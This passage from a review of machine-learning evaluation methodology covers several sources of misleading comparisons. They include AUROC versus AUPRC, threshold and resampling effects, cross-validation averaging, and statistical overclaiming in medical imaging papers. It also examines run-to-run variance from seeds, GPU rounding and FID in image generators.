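Choosing models by AUPRC can also favour one group of people over another. In a simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive. An artificial optimiser repeatedly tried 15 small random reshufflings of the ranking and kept the one with the best overall score. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved it in the group with more positives and worsened it in the other. On four real datasets, with models built from decision trees, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, and AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more as the difference in prevalence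 grew.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for uses where missing a positive is harmful, such as cancer screening. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are expensive and only the top of the ranking matters, as when choosing a few molecules for laboratory tests, provided that fairness between groups is not a concern.

Much of the evidence from Saito and Rehmsmeier still holds despite this criticism. They mainly defended the precision-recall curve as a way to see how a classifier would perform in use, while McDermott and colleagues object to using the area under it as a general-purpose score for choosing between models. AUROC looks flatteringly high on imbalanced data, which can mislead a reader judging whether a system is useful, but this does not by itself put two models in the wrong order. Imbalance still matters indirectly.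 With 20 positives among 1,000 scans, a false positive rate of 10% means 98 false alarms, which may be more than a clinic can check. Only the top of the ranking is then usable, and most of the ROC curve describes thresholds that nobody would choose. Haluška and colleagues therefore measure the area under only the part of the ROC curve with low false positive rates, though they admit that the cut-off is arbitrary.

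The general claim is still common. McDermott and colleagues found it in 424 publications, 167 of which cited no source for it. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a new method for imbalanced data, repeats the claim and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to metrics, gives similar advice.

AUROC and AUPRC both remain noisy when there are few positives. By Hanley and McNeil's standard 1982 formula, an AUROC of 0.90 on 20 positives and 980 negatives has a standard error of 0.046, and ten times as many negatives would leave that error practically unchanged. AUPRC can be even less stable, because a single swap near the top of the ranking can change it a lot. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) reports that with five or fewer positives, the standard error of average precision exceeds 0.10 and one change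 in the ranking can shift average precision by more than 0.2.

The software can also create a gap, because some programs calculate AUPRC by joining the points of the curve with straight lines, which can overestimate the area. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the overestimate is large for a model that gives every example the same score. On the 1,000 scans, such a model would get 0.51 by the straight-line method and 0.02 by average precision.

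### Gaps from thresholds and resampling

Precision, recall and F1 depend on the threshold as well as on the network. Suppose A flags 65 scans and 16 are true positives, while B flags 34 and 14 are true positives. B's precision is then 41%, and its F1 is 52%, compared with an F1 of 38% for A. A paper could report that A wins on recall or that B wins on F1. Yet both networks might rank the scans identically and differ only in how many they flag.

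In the theory of Loffredo and colleagues, imbalance in the training data mostly affects the classifier's bias term, a constant that works like a threshold. This constant affects F1 but not AUROC. A network can therefore rank scans well and still have a poor F1, only because the usual threshold of 0.5 does not suit it.

Resampling makes the classes in the training data more equal in size by adding copies or artificial examples of the minority class, or by removing examples of the majority class. If the researcher resamples for method A but not for method B, A's network will tend to flag more scans at the same threshold. If A then has a higher F1, the resampling might be the cause, and B might have gained as much from resampling or from a lower threshold.

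Haluška and colleagues compared 16 resampling methods with doing nothing, automatically training and tuning classifiers for each one, but not neural networks. By AUPRC, doing nothing had an average rank of 6.2 out of 17, slightly better than the 6.3 of SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial positives between real ones. They suggest that resampling sometimes looks better in other studies because those studies use F1 at an untuned threshold, and that tuning the threshold may have a similar effect to resampling. But resampling can do more than make up for a poor threshold. By the partial ROC area, which does not depend on a single threshold either, SMOTE had an average rank of 4.1, compared with 10.9 for doing nothing.

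A fair comparison gives both methods the same resampling options and sets both thresholds by the same rule, without using the test labels to find the best threshold. *VAE-Inf* gives an example of such a rule, in which every method flags a share of examples equal to the known share of the minority class. For 1,000 scans with 20 positives, each network would flag its 20 highest-scoring scans. For each network, precision, recall and F1 would then be equal, so neither network could gain on one of them by flagging more or fewer scans.

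### Gaps from splitting and averaging

A random split leaves the number of positives to chance. If 2% of a large collection is positive, a random test set of 1,000 will usually contain between 11 and 29 positives. Test sets drawn from the same collection for two different papers can thus have quite different prevalences, and precision and AUPRC will differ for that reason alone. A stratified split prevents this by keeping the proportion of each class the same in every part.

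The problem is worse in cross-validation, where the researcher divides the data into parts called folds and tests on each fold after training on the others. If the researcher randomly splits 1,000 scans, 20 of them positive, into ten folds, there is a more than 75% chance that at least one fold will have no positives. Recall and AUROC are undefined for such a fold.

Even with stratified folds, there are several ways to calculate F1. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, give an example with 1,504 texts, of which 15 are positive:

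| Fold | Positives | True positives | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 50% |

The average of the four folds' F1 values is 69%. Averaging precision and recall first and calculating F1 from those averages gives 73%. Adding up the counts from all folds and calculating F1 once gives 58%. All three figures come from the same predictions, so a researcher who compares a new method's 73% with a baseline's published 58% could report a 15-point improvement where there is none.

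A classifier may also flag nothing in some fold, which leaves precision undefined. In another of their examples, F1 computed from averaged precision and recall was 68% when such a fold counted as zero and 91% when the software skipped it. AUROC also depends on how the folds are combined. Averaging the areas from four folds gave 92%, but sorting all the scores into one ranking gave 80%, because the four classifiers' scores were on different scales.

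Forman and Scholz compared ways of computing F1 by simulating ten-fold cross-validation a million times with a classifier whose true F1 was 80%. Adding up the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all folds before computing F1 gave almost no bias. Averaging F1 over folds inflated the result when folds with undefined F1 were skipped, and lowered it when they were counted as zero, which penalises methods that flag few examples. They recommend adding up the counts for F1 and averaging over folds for AUROC. Adding up the counts removes nearly all the bias in F1, but with 15 positives the result is still very uncertain.

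### How often medical imaging papers claim too much

Medical imaging combines rare conditions with small test sets. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field. Of these, 126 covered image classification and 221 covered segmentation, which means outlining a structure such as a tumour. More than 80% printed the best method's results in bold to support a claim of superiority, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test. In the classification papers, the median lead in accuracy was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images.

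One study of 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers estimated the "probability of a false claim", meaning the probability, given the published results, that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. For classification, the calculation uses the number of images that only the first method gets right and the number that only the second gets right. It treats all possible underlying proportions as equally likely beforehand, updates on these counts, and then finds the probability that the second method is at least as good. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and it exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. To support a one-point lead in accuracy, a typical classification paper would need at least eight times as many test images, or about 4,000.

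The 86% is the share of papers whose evidence falls short of a threshold roughly equivalent to a one-sided test at 5%, not the share of claims that are false. The estimate also depends on a guess, because papers rarely report how often two methods are right on the same images. Christodoulou and colleagues assumed 67%, the median from their own experiments, or the nearest possible value when the published accuracies ruled out 67%. This is pessimistic for accurate methods. Two networks with accuracies of 92% and 91% must both be right on at least 83% of the images, and they reach that minimum only if they never fail on the same image. The earlier image classifiers were both right on 88.5% of 1,000 images, which makes the probability of a false claim about 10%, but assuming 83% would raise it to 22%. The main result held when Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with 47% and 83%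 instead of 67%, though for networks this accurate even 83% implies no shared failures.

The calculation is generous in using accuracy, the most common metric in the classification papers, because every test image then counts as evidence. If a paper's claim is about finding a rare disease and only 2% of its 500 test images are positive, recall is measured on only ten images.

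## How random initialisation, data order and hardware change the trained model

However large the test set, a second run of method A would produce a different model with a different score.

### What differs between two runs

Most of the randomness in training is deliberate. The program draws the initial weights at random so that similar parts of the network do not all learn the same thing. It shuffles the training examples, usually before every epoch (one pass through the training set), and works through them in small batches. Augmentation randomly crops or flips each image to add variety. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step. Some image generators use new random noise each time they compute the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A seed controls all of these draws.

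In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) list further sources of variation in software and hardware. Parallel processes that prepare the data may finish in a different order each time. Some libraries time several ways of doing the same calculation and keep the fastest, which can differ between runs. The order of additions can also vary, and this can change the result because computers round after every addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a large sum among thousands of threads and may add their results in the order they arrive, which depends on timing and can't be controlled by a seed.

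Shuffling the training data changes the rounding errors, even on a chip that always performs its operations in the same order. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trained ten small networks on Google's TPU chips with all 50,000 training images in a single batch, changing only the order of the images. In exact arithmetic the ten networks would have been identical, but they gave different labels to some test images.

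### How a change of one bit grows

Each training step moves the weights in the direction that would reduce the loss fastest from their current values. Two networks with slightly different weights therefore get slightly different updates. Whether the gap between their weights then grows or shrinks depends on the shape of the loss.

A toy example with a single weight w comes from Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*. The loss is w⁴/4 − w²/2, which has two valleys, at −1 and 1, and a ridge between them at 0. With learning rate η, one step is

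new w = w + η(w − w³)

Close to the ridge, w³ is negligible, so each step multiplies w by 1 + η. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1 and two runs start a ten-billionth above and below zero. The distance between them at first grows by 10% per step, and after about 260 steps one is near 1 and the other near −1. If two runs instead start close together near the bottom of the same valley, the distance between them shrinks by about 20% per step.

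Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with every source of randomness fixed. They then trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by a single bit, the smallest change the computer can store (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate. But across 100 runs with one-bit changes, pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images on average.

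Linear models, whose loss has only one valley, stayed almost exactly on their original path after a one-bit change and gave every test image the same label as before. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make the runs diverge.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when in training this sensitivity occurs. They copied a partly trained network, changed the copy slightly and trained both with identical random draws and deterministic arithmetic. They then blended the two sets of weights in different proportions and measured how far the loss rose between the two networks. A rise, which they call a barrier, means that the networks have settled in different valleys of the loss surface.

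Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through. After the halfway point, changes had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier. The distance between the networks did not grow exponentially, so the toy example is only a rough guide.

Training was more stable with a wider and shallower network, larger batches or a longer warm-up (an initial period with a reduced learning rate). Combining the wider network with a longer warm-up helped further but did not remove the sensitivity at the start of training. Networks already trained on other data were far more stable, although for some language tasks more of this earlier training made them less stable.

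Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let them differ, and the final accuracies varied nearly as much as if the runs had differed from the start. This may not contradict the evidence that a small change matters less later in training, because their runs received new random draws in every remaining epoch, a much larger disturbance than one small change. Accuracy can also differ between two networks in the same valley of the loss.

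### How much scores vary between runs

Summers and Dinneen also measured each source of randomness separately, with 100 runs for each row of this table:

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
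| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The measured standard deviation with all four sources varying together is 0.26 points, below the 0.47 expected if the sources were independent and their variances added. Any one of the sources can cause the same divergence between two runs, and adding the others hardly increases it. Fixing the initial weights while the order of the examples still varies therefore removes almost none of the noise.

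The pattern held on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where the standard deviation over 20 runs was 0.09 points for the one-bit change and 0.10 when all sources of randomness varied. Language models show a similar pattern. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did, though each figure comes from only five runs.

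Earlier studies often reported the range from the worst run to the best, which can look alarming. Pham and colleagues trained each network 16 times with the same settings. One small network, LeNet1, scored between 87.8% and 98.6%, and another, LeNet5, failed to learn in four of its 16 runs. A larger network still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% with all seeds fixed, so that only software and hardware could cause differences. Of 901 researchers and practitioners surveyed at the time, 84% did not know or were unsure that such variation existed.

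*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) reports results for 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, training for about 30 seconds with each. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, but the standard deviation was only 0.23 points. Doubling the training time for 500 seeds raised the average from 90.0% to 90.7% and left the standard deviation almost unchanged, at 0.20. Picard also trained three networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. The standard deviation was about 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds were about 0.4 points apart. The ImageNet figures probably understate the variation, as Picard acknowledges, because every run of a given network started from the same pretrained weights, apart from the final layer.

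The range of scores grows with the number of runs, so the two studies' ranges are not comparable. If scores follow a bell curve, 10,000 of them span nearly eight standard deviations on average, or about 1.8 points for Picard's scores. Picard's best and worst seeds are about as extreme as chance would produce, so there is no need to suppose that some seeds are special. Sixteen scores span about 3.5 standard deviations on average, so Pham and colleagues' 2.9-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The figure for a typical network is probably lower, because 2.9 points was the largest range they found with fixed seeds. All of these runs were also scored on the same test images, so a run that did better than others by luck may not do better on new images.

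Accuracy on a single class varies more between runs than overall accuracy does. In the 16 fixed-seed runs by Pham and colleagues, accuracy on images of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. Zhuang and colleagues found that the most variable class in CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation four times that of overall accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 23 times. Averaging across classes explains some of this. If classes varied equally and independently, each would vary 3.2 times as much as overall accuracy with ten classes and 10 times as much with 100. The remaining difference suggests that some classes are much less stable than others. In a set of celebrity photographs, the rate of missed positives varied 4.6 times as much for men as for the whole set. Men with the attribute being predicted made up only 0.8% of the training data.

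### The FID Lottery

The most detailed recent measurements concern programs that generate images. There is no correct label to count, so researchers usually compare a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An existing image classifier, Inception-V3, converts every image into a list of numbers called features. The calculation then finds the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g):

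FID = |μr − μg|² + trace(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

With only one feature, FID would be the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A lower FID is better. FID describes a whole set of images, so a single image has no FID.

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred SiT networks on ImageNet. A SiT network learns to turn random noise into an image. Each training step mixes fresh noise into the training images, so the loss itself is random. Generating images also requires fresh noise, so the same trained network gets a slightly different FID each time it is evaluated.

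In their main experiment, Dufour and colleagues measured how much FID varies between training runs and how much it varies between sets of images generated by the same network. They trained 25 networks that differed only in their training seeds and scored each one ten times, generating 50,000 new images each time. The average FID was 34.74, and the 250 scores ranged from 33.59 (best) to 35.69 (worst). The standard deviation was 0.137 among the ten scores of one network and 0.438 among the averages of the 25 networks, so training noise was 3.2 times as large as generation noise. Papers that report an error bar for FID often calculate it by generating more images from a single network, which leaves out the larger source of variation.

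They then varied one source of training noise at a time, with 24 or 25 runs for each:

| What varied | Standard deviation of FID between runs | Share of the full spread |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the loss | 0.336 | 77% |
| Initial weights | 0.294 | 67% |
| Order of examples | 0.221 | 51% |
| All three | 0.438 | 100% |

The shares add up to more than 100% partly because standard deviations do not add. But the total is still too high when they are squared before summing, 0.50 instead of 0.438. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the sources overlap. But a standard deviation estimated from 25 runs is uncertain by about 14%, so both this excess and the larger effect of loss noise compared with initial weights could be due to chance.

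A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that the sources interact. It tested ten sets of initial weights under 15 combinations of data order and loss noise. The set that performed best on average came first in only five of the 15, and most sets were among the best three in some combinations and the worst three in others. Such an interaction adds to the spread whichever source varies, so measuring the sources one at a time counts the interaction more than once.

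Larger networks did not have a smaller relative spread. After 2 million training steps, the results for 19 to 25 runs of each size were:

| Network | Average FID | Standard deviation between runs | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-S (smallest) | 41.1 | 0.31 | 0.74% |
| SiT-B | 23.3 | 0.29 | 1.24% |
| SiT-L | 14.8 | 0.25 | 1.72% |
| SiT-XL (largest) | 14.5 | 0.20 | 1.42% |

Across all sizes and stages of training, the relative spread had a median of 1.3%. At an FID of 15, the 95% interval is about ±0.4 for a single run and about ±0.5 for the difference between two runs. Published methods often differ by only 0.1. The best SiT-XL run needed 1 million steps to reach the FID that the worst reached after 2 million, so changing the seed could look like a doubling of training speed.

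The spread also depends on how the researcher generates the images. Most image generators have a guidance setting, which controls how strongly the image follows the requested category. Choosing the best guidance separately for every score cut the relative spread from 1.26% to 0.67%. It also moved eight of the 25 runs by at least five places in the ranking.

These figures apply to one type of network, one dataset and one way of training. Most of the results also held when Dufour and colleagues replaced Inception-V3 with a newer network, DINOv2, but they were still evaluating the same trained networks.

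### Why rounding matters more in some experiments

Dufour and colleagues also trained 24 networks with the same initial weights, data order and loss noise, so that the runs differed only in rounding, which varied because they used several GPUs. The final weights typically differed by 5% to 6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of FID between runs was only 0.047. Generation noise could account for most of that, since averaging ten scores with a standard deviation of 0.119 leaves an uncertainty of about 0.04. Dufour and colleagues concluded that rounding is not a meaningful source of variation in FID. However, Summers and Dinneen had found that changing one bit produced nearly the full variation in accuracy.

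FID is an average over many images, so it could hide differences between individual ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because FID still changed noticeably between seeds.

A more likely reason is that SiT training amplified the rounding differences much less. Two unrelated sets of weights of the same overall size would differ by about 141% of that size, so a difference of 5% to 6% means that the runs stayed close together, though one ended up 33% away. In Summers and Dinneen's classifier, even the smallest change grew until the networks were as different as networks started from unrelated weights. This would also explain why all sources of randomness had nearly the same effect there, while their effects seem less equal in SiT training.

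Other experiments confirm that amplification depends on the training setup. Kwok and colleagues found that it varies with the network's shape, the batch size and the warm-up. Jiménez-González and colleagues trained small networks on all the data at once and found that tiny differences grew exponentially only above a certain learning rate. The explanation for SiT remains an inference. Repeating the same-seed runs with settings known to make training less stable would test it directly.

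The effect of rounding also depends on what the researcher measures. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. They kept the seed and the data order fixed and changed only how the training program divided each batch for processing, which affects only rounding. Across six such divisions, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 33% to 46%, and the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 19% to 85%. Twenty runs with different seeds gave similar ranges, so rounding alone produced nearly as much variation as changing the seed.

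Reinforcement learning can also amplify small differences because the model learns from its own answers. If rounding changes one word of an answer, it changes the training data too. The reward also depended only on solving the puzzle, so it did not keep the admissions stable. Feng and colleagues tested this idea with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." Its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% between runs when training gave no rule for using it. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

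### Why a fixed seed does not make a comparison fair

Fixing the seed, and if necessary the order of the arithmetic, makes a run repeatable. In the invented comparison of image classifiers, anyone with the same code and hardware could reproduce A's original one-point lead, but they would only be repeating a lucky run of A and an unlucky run of B.

Giving both methods the same seed does not make randomness affect them equally. If the architectures differ, the same random numbers end up in different parts of the networks. Even if the methods start with identical weights, the first update that differs can set their training on separate paths. Good initial weights also guarantee little. In the experiment with ten sets of initial weights, the best set usually lost first place when the method stayed the same and only the data order and loss noise changed.

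*Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) proposes new training algorithms for language models. Its authors reran two of them in four settings with the same seed, and the loss changed by at most 0.0029. They describe this as a repeatability check rather than a test across independent seeds, which they lacked the resources to run for every combination. The reruns are evidence that rounding did not produce the reported gains, but a different seed might have changed the loss by more.

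It is fairer to compare a new recipe with reruns of the old one under different seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did this after its authors realised they had been treating the noise between runs as zero. Changing only the seed, which set some initial weights and the data order, produced variation roughly twice as large as the test-set noise researchers usually report.

Researchers can also reduce training noise. Summers and Dinneen raised and lowered the learning rate five times during a single run, saved the network at the end of each cycle and averaged the five networks' predictions. They also averaged predictions over flipped and shifted copies of each test image. Together these steps reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 0.26 to 0.16 points without extra training. However, they make predictions slower, and researchers who use them are comparing averaged predictions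 rather than single networks.

Deterministic arithmetic is still useful for finding bugs, auditing a system or isolating one cause of variation, as in the same-seed runs, but it can slow training. Zhuang and colleagues measured ten common image networks on three GPU models released between 2016 and 2018. Deterministic training took between 101% and 211% of the normal GPU time, because the software could no longer choose the fastest version of each calculation. In a small test network, the slowdown grew with the size of the filters that scan the image. With the largest filters, the time reached 746% of normal on the oldest GPU, 241% on a newer one and 196% on the third.

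More recent papers report how much determinism slows attention, the operation that lets a language model relate the words of a text to one another. *DASH* (2026) reports that determinism slows the training calculation for attention by up to 37.9% in FlashAttention-3, a widely used program, and offers a schedule that makes the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a slowdown of up to 25% for the newer FlashAttention-4. A whole training run slows by less, because attention is only part of the work.

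In a comparison of methods, computing time is usually better used for more seeds than for making each run deterministic. Of the ten image networks Zhuang and colleagues tested, VGG-19 slowed down the most when made deterministic, taking 185% of its normal time on one of the GPUs. At that rate, only five deterministic runs fit in the time of ten ordinary ones.

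## Whether differences between seeds are differences in model quality

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) examines whether networks from high-scoring seeds, such as Picard's best on CIFAR-10, also do better on new images of the same kind.

### Lucky runs on a second set of images

Jordan trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 4, 16 or 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs of each length that differed only in their random draws. Jordan also tested 60,000 untrained networks. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 1.87 percentage points without training, 0.56 after 4 epochs, 0.19 after 16 and 0.15 after 64. At 64 epochs, average accuracy was 94.42%, but some networks exceeded 95%, making over a tenth fewer errors than average.

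Jordan then divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some networks were really better, those that did well on the first half would tend to do well on the second. They did after 4 epochs of training, but after 64 epochs, the best quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, the same networks were about 0.27 points above average on the first half. The single best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

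### Errors as independent coin tosses

Only some of the runs label the hard images correctly. Jordan hypothesizes that a run's results are like tosses of a separate biased coin for each image, so a network that gets one hard image right is no more likely than others to get the next one right. For example, 36.2% of the 64-epoch networks labelled one test image correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If these errors are independent, 21.97% of networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. Of nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

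If εᵢ is the share of runs that mislabel image i, independent errors on n images would give

variance of test accuracy between runs = (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For 64 epochs of training, the hypothesis predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. For 4 epochs, it predicts 0.22 points, far below the observed 0.56, so it fails for short training.

The usual formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives 0.23 points for the 64-epoch networks. This is larger than the variation between runs because it describes how much one network's accuracy would vary across new sets of images. On a fixed set, most images are so easy that nearly every run labels them correctly, so they add almost nothing to the variation between runs.

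### Estimating the real spread

A network that is really better will do better on many images at once. Errors on different images then tend to occur in the same runs, and test accuracy varies more than independent coin tosses would. Jordan proved that this excess, with a tiny correction, is an unbiased estimate of how much accuracy varies between runs on the whole population of images:

real variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

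"Unbiased" means that the estimate is right on average over possible test sets. For the 64-epoch networks, the estimate is the square root of 0.149² − 0.145², or about 0.034 points (Jordan's unrounded figure is 0.033). For the 4-epoch networks it is 0.52 points, so most of their spread came from real differences between the networks.

After 64 epochs, the variance between runs in test-set accuracy was about 20 times the variance in their accuracy on the population. If one run scores a percentage point above average on the test set, its expected lead on new images is only about a twentieth of a point. Jordan found a similar result with 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, where the standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 0.118 points on the test images and an estimated 0.034 points on the population.

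This makes it safer to draw conclusions about a method from one trained model, at least for training of this kind. By Jordan's figures, McNemar's test would report a significant difference between two of the 64-epoch networks about 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Reimers and Gurevych found much higher rates with their word-labelling networks, which suggests that their runs differed more in quality.

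Jordan concludes that one run per configuration is enough when all runs are equally good, which is reasonable advice for someone who wants a good model. In a comparison of methods, more runs still help somewhat, because averaging them reduces the random variation between runs. For the CIFAR-10 recipe, averaging many runs would reduce the uncertainty about its accuracy on new images from about 0.23 percentage points to 0.18. Reducing it further would require more test images.

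### Predicting the noise from the error rate

For tasks with two classes, Jordan also derived a way to estimate the spread without repeating the training:

variance of test accuracy between runs ≈ error rate/(2n)

The formula assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group. If 30% of runs label certain images "cat", then 30% of those images should show cats. More generally, of the images that a share q of runs label positive, a share q should be positive. A share 1 − q of runs get those positive images wrong, and a share q of runs get the remaining, negative images wrong. The error rate across all these images is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, or 2q(1 − q). If a run scores 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, its score on each image has a variance of q(1 − q) across runs, whichever label is true, so the error rate is exactly twice the variance. Averaging over n independent images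 gives the formula.

With an error rate of 8% on 1,000 images, the standard deviation between runs is √(0.08/2,000), or 0.63 percentage points. A gap of 0.9 points between two runs of the same recipe would be ordinary.

Jordan tested the formula on the 511 ways of dividing CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups, and it predicted the variance almost exactly (R² = 0.996). The formula leaves out any real variance in quality between seeds, so it is accurate only when that variance is small. With k classes, the same reasoning gives only a lower limit on the variance, error rate/(kn). For the ten-class task, this limit corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.07 points, half the observed value.

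The calibration assumption comes from *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021). They found that two runs of the same recipe disagree on about as many images as each gets wrong. For runs on the same training data, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. They proved that the two rates match if the runs are calibrated as a group, but did not prove why networks should be calibrated in this way. The networks from Summers and Dinneen fit the pattern, with an error rate of about 10% and a disagreement rate of 10.6%.

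Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration worsens as runs disagree more and can change when the test data differ from the training data. Checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels from that dataset. The formula is therefore least reliable on hard or unfamiliar data, where the spread between runs is also most interesting.

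### Searching for a good seed

If runs hardly differ in quality, a researcher who tries many seeds and keeps the best mostly selects the network that happens to suit the test images. The best score also rises with the number of seeds tried.

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, treats the seed as a hyperparameter to be tuned like any other. Bethard accepts trying several seeds and keeping the one with the best validation score, combining networks trained with different seeds, and measuring how sensitive a method is to the seed. But Bethard considers it risky to use one fixed seed, because the method might do better with another, or to compare methods by score distributions in which only the seed varies.

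The reason for the second objection depends on the researcher's aim. A researcher who wants the best model each method can produce learns little from runs that are mostly suboptimal. For that aim, Bethard would tune the seed along with the other hyperparameters and resample the test set to measure the uncertainty. A researcher who wants to compare all the models the two methods can produce should vary all the hyperparameters, because varying the seed alone covers only a small and biased part of the range. Bethard read 85 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, and classed 48 as risky, half for each of the two objections.

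Jordan's results weaken the case for tuning the seed in stable training, where even a search on validation data gains almost nothing. But Bethard's main example is fine-tuning language models, which means further training a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In fine-tuning, the quality of the runs does sometimes vary. Bethard cites work in which simple models beat published results from more complex ones after a search over seeds.

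### Short training and unstable fine-tuning

Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task that involves judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. MRPC has 407 validation examples and 1,725 test examples.

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated real standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
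| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For BERT-base, the 15% of seeds that scored best on the validation set were only 0.09 points above average on the test set, so a search over seeds would have been nearly useless. For BERT-large, about 86% of the variance on the test set came from real differences in model quality, so a search makes sense. Earlier work that Jordan cites suggests that a warm-up and longer training at a lower learning rate can reduce this variation between seeds, which would reduce the need for a search.

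In a more recent example, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a large language model to reason in Greek with three different seeds, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. The choice of questions cannot explain a gap this large. The low-scoring run also failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and its logic score was about 20 points lower. With one of the paper's recipes, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it began answering "unknown" instead. The paper interprets this as a shift in which answer the model tends to give, rather than a loss of ability.

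Image generators can also differ in substance between runs, as Dufour and colleagues found with FID.

For ordinary image classifiers, Jordan got the highest accuracy and the lowest variance at a learning rate of 0.5. Doubling the rate raised the standard deviation on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points but increased the estimated real variance fivefold. A researcher who looks only at the spread of test scores could easily miss this increase.

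### Test data unlike the training data

Runs that are equally good on familiar data can differ on data of another kind. Jordan scored the 1,000 ImageNet networks on four additional test sets:

| Test set | Estimated real standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, meant to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, shifted | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, shifted | 0.181 |
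| ImageNet-Sketch, shifted | 0.257 |

The standard deviation of real accuracy on sketches is 0.257 points, so the best and worst of 50 runs will differ by more than a point on average. Seeds that did well on sketches also tended to do well on ImageNet-R (R² = 0.14), which contains many sketch-like pictures. R² was below 0.01 for every other pair of test sets, so there is little sign that some seeds produce more robust models in general.

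Jordan does not know why the spread grows, but one possible reason is that the training data often fit more than one rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a task where the data are known to do so. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses was also properly nested, so a network could classify the strings correctly either by counting parentheses or by checking the nesting.

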